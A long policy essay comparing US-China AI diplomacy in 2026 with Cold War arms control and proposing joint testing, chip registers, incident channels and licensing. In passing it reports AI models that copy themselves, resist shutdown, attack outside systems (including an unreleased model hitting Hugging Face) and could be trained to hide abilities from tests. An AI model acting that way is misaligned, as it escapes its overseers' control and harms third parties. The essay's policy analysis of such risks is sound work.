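Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it does not explain what the guardrails are. It also reports that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest, but without going into what it meant.

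Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the presidents' agreement on human involvement in military uses of AI a major achievement, but he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second would let the drone choose as long as a person had ordered the operation. Armed forces in both countries are working on such drones, so only the first version would restrict them much.

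Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a wider and vaguer request from Xi, that the two countries coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

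It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. The presidents' conversation might loosely count as the promised "exchange", but it lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left no time for technical work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the two governments do

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He warned that rules could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). This fits his slogan that whoever wins AI wins. Opposing global regulation does not rule out a deal with China alone, but if Trump thinks rules would hold America back, he has little reason to want one.

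Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the chips China can use, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, the company's second tier. He also called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks.

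Chip controls are poor evidence of which danger Washington fears. An American official who feared losing control of AI might want to keep chips from China to reduce the number of developers who could make a fatal mistake, but an official who cared only about winning might want the same policy. The two would disagree about limiting American developers, where the administration has so far relied on a voluntary accord and a few improvised orders.

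American public spending on the problem has also been small. In 2024 Congress gave the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, up to $10 million. At the rate Furman gives, companies in the United States spend that much on data centres about every six minutes.

China has more rules, and some of its documents describe loss of control bluntly. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a voluntary safety framework that lists the risk of AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for monitoring and assessing AI's risks, but China's most detailed binding rules cover what chatbots may say and how companies label AI-generated material. Those rules would exist even if nobody in Beijing worried about superintelligence, because the Communist Party already censored the internet.

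The Chinese government also wants AI adopted quickly. In August 2025 its cabinet set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. After the Washington summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Xi has called for human control more often and more consistently than Trump, but he has not offered to hold back a Chinese model. Because China is some months behind the United States, it also has an obvious interest in persuading the Americans to be careful.

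### What Chinese scholars make of the nuclear comparison

An article from Peking University in 2025 called the nuclear analogy a "trap". Chinese readers have their own reasons to distrust the analogy. Most American accounts describe the 1963 test ban as a success, but China, which had no bomb yet, denounced it as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly. The Chinese government had some grounds for suspicion, since Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop the Chinese bomb programme. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. A proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead could easily remind Chinese officials of this history.

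Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing identify shared dangers one at a time. An article from the university's centre for international security, CISS, borrows three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions of advanced systems, and harm to society as a whole. It recommends starting with misuse, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. Another CISS text warns that small groups could acquire abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and that "neither China nor the United States benefits" from this. It adds that a government could mistake a third party's AI-enabled cyberattack for deliberate escalation by its rival. One Tsinghua scholar calls a sweeping US–China framework for cooperation unrealistic and prefers narrow measures, such as joint exercises and agreed definitions of terms.

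Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had similar hopes for the May summit. Their paper *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) examines whether the two countries can move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical management of risks.

These scholars often write in English for foreign readers, and their government may pay more attention to what its engineers and generals say in Chinese. Still, their agenda overlaps with an American one. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also argues for narrow talks about cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. It says the Geneva meeting stalled and recommends delegations that pair senior officials with real technical experts. Under this proposal, the two sides would share good technical practices but not negotiate limits, and they would leave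 out export controls and open-source policy.

Starting with terrorists and criminals makes sense, because both governments dislike them and neither has to trust the other much. But it requires little restraint between the two rivals. In the 1960s the superpowers agreed fairly readily that other countries should not get the bomb, while their own arsenals kept growing. If the talks leave out open-source policy, they will not cover the models that a terrorist could most easily copy, which pose much of the danger on which the two sides come closest to agreeing.

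Other Chinese commentators doubt that the Americans are sincere. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and correctly expected more American controls whatever the talks produced. Molotov had been similarly suspicious of American motives for the Baruch Plan.

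### What the public thinks

People in China are much happier about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. In November 2025, the communications firm Edelman reported that 87 percent of its Chinese respondents trusted AI and 54 percent welcomed greater use of it, compared with 32 percent and 17 percent of its American respondents.

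Neither survey measures fear of a catastrophe. A person can distrust chatbots because they make things up, or like them and still worry about superintelligence. Online panels in China also include too many educated city dwellers, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology the government promotes. Both surveys came before the break-ins of 2026. But differences of 44 and 55 percentage points are too large for these problems to explain entirely.

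Americans are therefore more worried about AI than the Chinese are, yet their president rejects regulation while Xi asks for safeguards. American voters can push their government towards caution, and some politicians responded to them after the break-ins. Xi is under no comparable pressure. His warnings are a little more credible because he does not need them to please anyone at home, but he could also drop them without complaint there.

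### How many of the five conditions hold?

| Condition | Late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both believe the harm is real | Partly | Agreement on misuse and military accidents, much less on loss of control |
| Each expects to suffer it | Partly | Both would suffer from an accidental war or an engineered virus, but Washington still treats a lead as protection |
| Each knows the other believes this | Barely | Common texts since 2024, and deep suspicion of the motives behind them |
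| Each can see whether the other holds back | No | No inspections or agreed exchange of data, and no limit to check |
| Those who agree control the builders | Partly | Beijing has strong means of pressure, while Washington's legal powers are uncertain |

The first row would be stronger if it covered only nuclear command. Belief and exposure have both held there since Lima, and each government knows what the other has said. The position is much weaker for frontier models. Trump and Xi have both spoken publicly about superintelligence or human control, but neither has described an AI disaster for which his own country's developers were to blame. Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy was convincing partly because it described what would happen to the Soviet Union if it attacked.

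### An early stage, or only words?

An optimist can compare 2026 to 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. They could agree on it because it required so little of them. Like the hotline, the AI channel that Washington and Beijing now have on paper limits no weapons. The American and Chinese presidents have met three times in a year, and a fourth meeting is weeks away. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have also extended the subject from nuclear command to military operations generally.

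But the hotline followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders personally, and their governments were already negotiating a test ban. No comparable agreement on AI is under negotiation, and the break-ins of 2026 frightened American companies far more than they frightened Xi.

A pessimist can point out that the two governments began a dialogue in 2024 and let it lapse after one meeting. Since then they have agreed to talk again and promised to keep humans in charge of decisions that neither had proposed to hand over. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), an assurance that may not outlast either man's time in office.

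The pessimist has the stronger case so far, since neither country has given up anything it wanted. But a Cold War meeting suggests that talks without concessions can still be useful. In July 1955 Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders in Geneva, and they settled almost nothing. Khrushchev later recalled coming home with the impression that the Americans probably feared the Soviet Union as much as it feared them. The first treaty still took another eight years. If Trump and Xi have privately learned something similar about each other, the public record would be about as thin as it is now.

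How the two governments use the incident channel may help show which reading is right. If Washington used it to warn Beijing that an American model had escaped control, before anyone else found out, it would be giving up some secrecy and pride to address a shared danger. If each government uses it only to complain about the other's hackers, the channel will repeat the 2024 Geneva talks.

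## How did scientists carry the danger across the Cold War divide, and can they do it for AI?

American and Soviet scientists were discussing limits on missile defences in 1964, five years before their governments began to negotiate them. Their conversations are the best-known case of experts helping rival governments see the same danger, and an obvious model for people who hope AI researchers can do this for the United States and China.

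### Where the idea of arms control came from

*The emergence of cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, traces the idea of nuclear arms control to a loose group of American strategists and scientists. Adler calls such a group an "epistemic community", meaning a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. The group included economists such as Thomas Schelling, who used game theory to show how enemies could both gain by limiting weapons, and scientists who had worked in the big wartime laboratories. One member, Jerome Wiesner of MIT, ran the staff of a 1957 government study of how to defend the country. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts.

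In Adler's account, these experts developed the idea in the United States, and the American government chose it over rival ideas as its basis for negotiation. Soviet experts and officials then adopted it from the Americans, and the 1972 ABM Treaty formalized it. The experts' strong opponents included strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. Most senior American officers found the new theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not target Soviet forces.

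Adler thinks the experts had so much influence because there had been no nuclear war to learn from. Leaders based their expectations of such a war largely on theories and models that only a few people could produce. Leaders thinking about superintelligence are in a similar position.

### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

The experts' most surprising claim was that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely, by encouraging the rival to build more missiles and by giving an advantage to whoever struck first. They put it to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one met in 1957, and at smaller meetings that grew out of them. When the conferences began, scientists from the two countries had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. The Soviet government hoped to use the meetings for propaganda and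 monitored its own delegates. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani tests the evidence that these discussions changed Soviet policy, most of which comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

In 1964 American scientists proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. The main witnesses to this change are two Americans who met him before and after it, and they attributed it to the smaller meetings.

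The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was harder to convince. In February 1967 he discussed missile defence with British ministers in London. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes from the British record. Kosygin said he fully understood that defences stimulate the other side to build more offensive weapons. But he called the American view that attack was cheaper than defence "obscurantism and misanthropy", and asked what kind of philosophy it was to look for the cheapest way to kill people. He also expected that any money saved on defences would go into offensive missiles.

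Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the case to Kosygin again that June at the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". President Johnson told Kosygin that the United States wanted to discuss offensive weapons too. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had compared the two costs. Johnson urged him to explore McNamara's views further.

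In August the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated that his government had been debating the question at length. He said that opponents of an agreement, apparently the Soviet military, could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute (National Security Archive, 1967). The scientists may have mattered because a physicist could dispute those arguments.

That December seven Americans, including Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Soviet academicians in Moscow. The minutes, the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, show that the Soviet hosts put "reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin" on the agenda. Alexander Shchukin, who later joined the Soviet delegation to the official arms talks, asked whether missile defence had led the Americans to put several warheads on one missile. George Rathjens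 replied that it had, and that the United States was perhaps overreacting. The Americans were learning from the Soviets too, and when one Soviet participant pointed out that his government had long proposed cutting offensive and defensive weapons together, Wiesner agreed that the two belonged in the same negotiation.

Kissinger became national security adviser thirteen months later, and official talks began in November 1969. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) writes that Soviet leaders were convinced of the need to limit defences by the time the two governments signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It also supposes that they first heard about the link between offence and defence in detail at Glassboro. The London record makes this unlikely, at least for Kosygin, who had already known the argument for months and disliked it.

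### How much did the scientists cause?

Rani finds strong evidence that the meetings changed the minds of Soviet scientists, but only weak evidence that those scientists persuaded their government. The scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, but there is very little record of what they said to them. Soviet leaders did begin to use the American reasoning, though they may have done so to show that they were ready to bargain.

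Rani considers two explanations for why Soviet leaders signed the treaty about equally likely. They may have lost faith in their own missile defences, in which case they gave up little by signing and would have done so without the scientists' warnings. Or they may still have had hopes for the technology, in which case the warnings were probably crucial. A historian who commented on her study warned against judging unofficial talks by their most famous success. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much such talks could achieve at best.

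In a 1983 letter, a group in the Soviet Academy of Sciences credited American physicists with persuading senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes the letter. But the group was writing after President Reagan had announced a new missile defence programme, and it had good reason to flatter American scientists because it wanted them to oppose him.

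Better documents may not settle how scientists conveyed the nuclear danger across the Cold War divide. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the privacy of Pugwash's conferences and its complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Kubbig (1998) finds that the sources show both Pugwash's importance as a forum and its limits.

The American offer may also explain part of the change. Kosygin had objected that limiting only defences would free money for offensive missiles, and Johnson's promise to discuss both partly met this objection. The scientists probably helped most by giving technical arguments to Soviet officials who already wanted a deal and had to answer their generals.

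### Fallout and *The Day After*

Public fear reached leaders differently, through protests and campaigns. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but not keen to halt nuclear testing until protests in the United States and abroad over radioactive fallout pushed his administration towards doing so. Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, later gave protesters such as Women Strike for Peace more credit for the 1963 test ban than he gave the arms controllers inside the government. In the early 1980s, a campaign to freeze the American and Soviet arsenals led the Reagan administration to open talks earlier than it had planned.

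On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the slow deaths of survivors. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. The film moved him, but it fitted policies he already had. Surveys found that it changed few viewers' opinions. According to a popular story, the White House sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting his film with helping to bring about the INF Treaty, but Meyer has said that no such telegram existed.

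Public alarm could push Washington into talks, but Soviet leaders faced no comparable protests at home and had to be persuaded by other means.

### Who talks about AI?

The nearest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in England in October 2023. The leading American participant has been Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the leading Chinese participant has been Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also won the award, has been central too. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including seeking power, and copying or improving itself without human approval.

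Six months later, a Chinese standards committee named self-copying and power-seeking in its safety framework. The resemblance suggests that the dialogues had some influence, but Chinese officials could have found the same ideas in published papers. Yao is well placed to be heard, since Xi Jinping sent him a letter in June 2024 praising his work as a teacher. Any effect of the dialogues on American policy is harder to find.

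The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, summarises research and does not recommend policies. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and China both signed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. The senior advisers to the first edition, published in January 2025, included Yao, Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who argues with a co-author that AI is a normal technology. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. China supported it, but the United States, which had supported the first, declined to. The report has at least supplied a common vocabulary. Scholars at Tsinghua use its categories of risk when they propose topics for talks with Washington.

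Government safety institutes have done the least to bring the United States and China together. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, launched an international network of institutes in November 2024 without China. The members agreed to develop common ways of testing models and have run joint tests. China formed a counterpart in early 2025 from existing laboratories and universities. The American institute, now called CAISI, tests Chinese models, but it treats them as a rival's products.

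Company leaders took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi met Trump in Washington. The four invited speakers were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. None represented a Chinese developer. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted international standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

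The governments' replies differed widely. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation and equal weight on development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the American position as a rejection of international controls.

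Two days later the White House announced a US–China channel for AI incidents, similar to what Bengio and Altman had requested. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) suggests that the executives' statements that month helped create the conditions for the summit. But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already working on such a channel the weekend before the briefing, so the idea cannot have come from the speeches to the Council.

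### What AI researchers lack

Nobody at the 1967 Moscow meeting disputed what a warhead would do to a city. Scientists could agree on that and still argue about whether missile defence makes war more likely, a theory about how frightened leaders behave that Edward Teller and other physicists rejected. AI researchers disagree about the danger itself. The first *International AI Safety Report* found that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely.

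*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that nuclear weapons inspectors use physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. A Chinese scientist who came home from a dialogue convinced of the danger would therefore have less evidence to show a doubtful minister than Artsimovich had.

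The nuclear scientists also had inside knowledge and official standing. Paul Doty, who led the American group in Moscow, told his hosts that the group's views were close to the administration's and that it had good contacts in government. In AI, much of the best evidence belongs to companies. Their executives can describe what unreleased models do, but they have products to sell. At the Security Council, for example, Amodei also cited a discovery by Anthropic that might lead to new gene therapies. Academics such as Russell and Yao are easier to believe in this respect, but they usually cannot examine a frontier model before its release.

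In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones (2025) recommends inviting company staff to unofficial talks. This would bring in better evidence, though Jones notes that AI experts reportedly trust private companies less than international organisations. Staff would also hesitate to tell a competitor, especially a Chinese one, what their newest model can do. Kissinger returned to arms control half a century after the Moscow meeting. In 2023, he and the political scientist Graham Allison noted that private companies were driving AI but still urged Washington to begin serious talks with China, as Fujimoto and Benz recount.

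Trust took time to build even among the nuclear scientists. Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the ABM Treaty, and Rani thinks the frequent smaller meetings were crucial. Participants in the AI dialogues met only four times in the first two years. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

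The largest gap in the AI case, though, may be the lack of an American proposal. In Adler's account, the scientists' idea became a treaty because the American government adopted it and took it to Moscow. American policy was not entirely consistent, since McNamara announced a light missile defence against China three months after lecturing Kosygin, but the United States was asking for a limit that would bind both countries. It has not asked China for a joint limit on frontier models, so a Chinese official persuaded by Bengio or Yao would have no American offer to recommend.

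## Which missing features could be built for AI?

Engineers cannot make a president want a joint limit, and only a president who wants one can offer it. But the superpowers built some of what made nuclear restraint possible, including the hotline, inspections and rules for counting warheads. Researchers and officials have proposed similar measures for AI.

### Joint testing instead of a disaster

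Hiroshima showed both superpowers what a nuclear weapon does. American and Chinese experts could run the same tests for dangerous AI abilities, either together or separately in their own countries (mirrored testing), and see the same result.

The nearest nuclear precedent is a joint experiment in 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Senate had not approved it. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada with their own instruments, and the next month Americans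 did the same in Kazakhstan. The experiment frightened nobody, but it gave both sides measurements they could believe. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, with new rules for inspection.

An AI version could have five steps:

1. The two sides choose a danger that neither wants, such as a model that copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown. They write down beforehand what would count as showing it.
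2. They fix the details that change scores, such as the software around the model and the number of attempts.
3. Both test the same open-weight model, to check that they get the same answer.
4. Each tests its own best unreleased model while experts from the other side watch.
5. They announce only whether the danger appeared.

They could take the third step now, and even friendly governments need the practice. When American, British and Singaporean testers jointly examined one of Meta's models in 2024, they found that small differences in method changed the results. Scott Bessent said in November that he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is much less than sharing results, but governments would need common methods for shared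 results to mean much.

A joint test result should persuade a sceptic more than a rival's announcement, because the rival might make the announcement even if it were false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that frontier models can copy themselves and resist shutdown. The official thinks Washington would be 90 percent likely to announce this ability if it were real, and 60 percent likely if it were not, because the announcement might slow China down. Hearing the announcement should then raise the official's estimate only to about 14 percent. If a joint test would also detect the ability 90 percent of the time, but give a false alarm only 5 percent of the time, a positive result should raise the estimate to about 67 percent.

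Inspections of AI models would have to keep secret the developer's model weights, the test questions, and the model's full answers about biology, which could amount to a recipe for a weapon. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had a similar problem, because the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. An AI test that reports only yes or no could protect secrets in the same way. But a developer can train a model to hide an ability from such a test, while Soviet engineers had no way to stop a warhead from emitting neutrons.

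A striking result might also encourage racing. If a test showed that a model could shut down a power grid, generals in both countries would learn that the weapon works, as Stalin did from Hiroshima. Testing first whether models obey is safer, since no army wants a weapon that ignores orders. Even then, a government might conclude that it needed better engineers rather than fewer powerful models. A reassuring result can also mislead, because a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities today may pass it in six months, or with better software around it.

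### Registering chips instead of launchers

Satellites let the superpowers count missile launchers. Governments could similarly register specialised AI chips and monitor the large data centres that hold them. Baker made an early, detailed case for this in 2023 by asking what had made nuclear verification work.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. To find secret sites, inspectors also rely on tips from intelligence agencies. Early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb. Governments then strengthened the system. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had grown out of weaker ones. For example, inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and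 the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

Baker concluded that checking large-scale AI training could become about as hard as problems nuclear inspectors had already managed, if governments prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to check what chips were doing without exposing their owners' data, and a limited inspection system, started early, with enough legal authority to expand quickly if political will appeared. By Baker's rough calculation, the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear power. The conclusion does not show that states would agree to such checks, and Baker expected them to accept lower costs for AI because they gave its dangers a lower priority.

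A register could require factories in both countries to record each advanced chip, and owners to report where they installed it and whether they sold it. Inspectors would count samples on site and compare the totals with satellite photographs and electricity use. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help look for undeclared sites.

Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the recorded training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the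 time. If it used only 1,000, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance of catching one.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Baker's team warns that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford argue that existing hardware would be enough to check some agreements, but that others need new tools.

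| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs and power records | Where the largest sites are | Ready now |
| Sales records and on-site counts | How many chips an owner has | Ready once governments agree to access |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a chip is | Available for some chips |
| Devices attached to chips, with reruns of sampled work | Whether a site is training a large model | Needs prototypes and hostile testing |
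| Checks built into new chips | Whether each chip follows agreed rules | Needs years, and then replacement of older chips |

Timing a chip's replies to a server can show roughly where the chip is, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out Shanghai. Nvidia revealed in December 2025 that it had built optional software to check location this way. Five months earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected back doors in chips it sold there. Beijing is unlikely to trust an American company's software to report on Chinese data centres, so the United States and China would need equipment that both could take apart.

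The number of owners a register covers depends on its threshold. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and, at 40 percent of full speed, would take about five years to reach that limit. The monitoring threshold therefore leaves a wide safety margin against cheating and better training methods. It would also cover universities and small firms that a treaty about the largest data centres could leave out.

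The main weakness of a chip register would be chips that owners had already hidden, just as undeclared sites defeated the early nuclear inspections. A register of Chinese chips would also reveal how many good ones China can make. Beijing would be giving up a bargaining advantage, American ignorance of its progress, and would want something in return. Henry Wallace described the Soviet Union as having the same kind of advantage in 1946. As training methods improved, a cheat would also need fewer chips.

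### Incident notification instead of a shared crisis

Kennedy and Khrushchev learned from the same crisis at the same time. Governments that told each other about AI accidents might learn from smaller scares, and would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

Nuclear history has several models for emergency communication. According to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington during the Cuban crisis had to hand their telegrams to a messenger and hope that he took them straight to the Western Union office. The hotline fixed that problem, and leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967. In 1971 the superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. The convention that followed Chernobyl also lists what a warning must contain, including the time and place of the accident, its assumed cause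 and how it may develop.

The hardest part to design for AI is the trigger for a response. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), California law counts a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so they would not have qualified. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes three events that would call for an international response before anyone confirmed harm: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leak, or a developer loses control of a model. The paper borrows the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even one case of smallpox.

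They tested all eight criteria on ten cases. Five warranted an international response, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. One of those three involved military AI choosing targets, and it was excluded because the criteria follow existing laws that exempt military uses. A channel between Washington and Beijing would have to cover military uses, because the two governments' stated fears are most alike on military accidents.

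A first message could give the time, the kind of model, whether copies were still running, what the developer had done to stop them, and what the other country should look for on its own networks. It would leave out model weights and instructions for repeating the attack.

It would also have to arrive quickly. The European Union's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from 2 to 15 days, but Claude Mythos 5's booby-trapped program reached fifteen outside systems in about an hour. A first alert within 24 hours of discovery, followed by a fuller report within a week or two, would be more useful, though no deadline would help with incidents that nobody had noticed.

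A government could misuse the channel by launching a cyberattack and then reporting it as a runaway model. Even an honest government might keep quiet for fear that its rival would publish the report or use it to justify sanctions. The two sides could agree to keep reports confidential and not to treat them as admissions of blame. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules already separate accident investigation from blame. Neither side should promise to believe every report, and a joint review afterwards would let each side check the report against its own evidence.

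The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 has little of this in public.

| Part | What a useful channel needs | What the two governments have published |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | A short list of events to report before anyone confirms harm | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no definition |
| Contents | Enough detail to contain the problem, without weights or attack instructions | Nothing |
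| Deadlines | A first alert within a day of discovery, then a fuller report | Nothing |
| Protection against misuse | Confidentiality, no admission of blame, joint review | Nothing |

The original American proposal set a threshold for reporting incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted each country to notify the other of incidents serious enough to be national security events. That would probably leave out near misses, which offer lessons with the least harm, and each government would decide for itself what was serious. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American fact sheet on the summit dropped even this threshold. The two governments may have settled more in private, but companies cannot prepare to report events that nobody has described to them.

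Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose filling most of these gaps with a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on the two countries' regular talks about safety at sea, and argue that such talks last when they are frequent and narrow. The precedent is mixed, however, because a channel doesn't help if one side refuses to use it when relations are bad. China called off the sea talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

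Governments also cannot share information that companies do not give them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious AI incidents. Of its 105 records on the subject, 78 were findings that no such rule existed.

### Licensing instead of state ownership

The American government could keep a promise about its warheads because it owned them. Licensing would give it some of the same control over privately owned AI models. A law would define which models needed a licence, probably by training compute and test results. Developers would notify the government before a large training run and let officials test the model at set stages. Officials could then approve the model, attach conditions or refuse, and a court could review the decision. If the government later agreed on a limit with China, it could write that limit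 into every licence.

AI regulation could follow the example of nuclear power. American companies need a licence to run a reactor, and government inspectors have worked permanently at the power stations since the late 1970s. Inspectors based inside an AI company could see evidence that METR saw at Anthropic but could not publish.

Giving reviewers access to a model before release would come too late for some dangers. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, as was one of the models that broke into companies during Anthropic's tests. The voluntary reviews under the June 2026 order would not have covered either case in time. A licence would also need to cover training and use inside the company.

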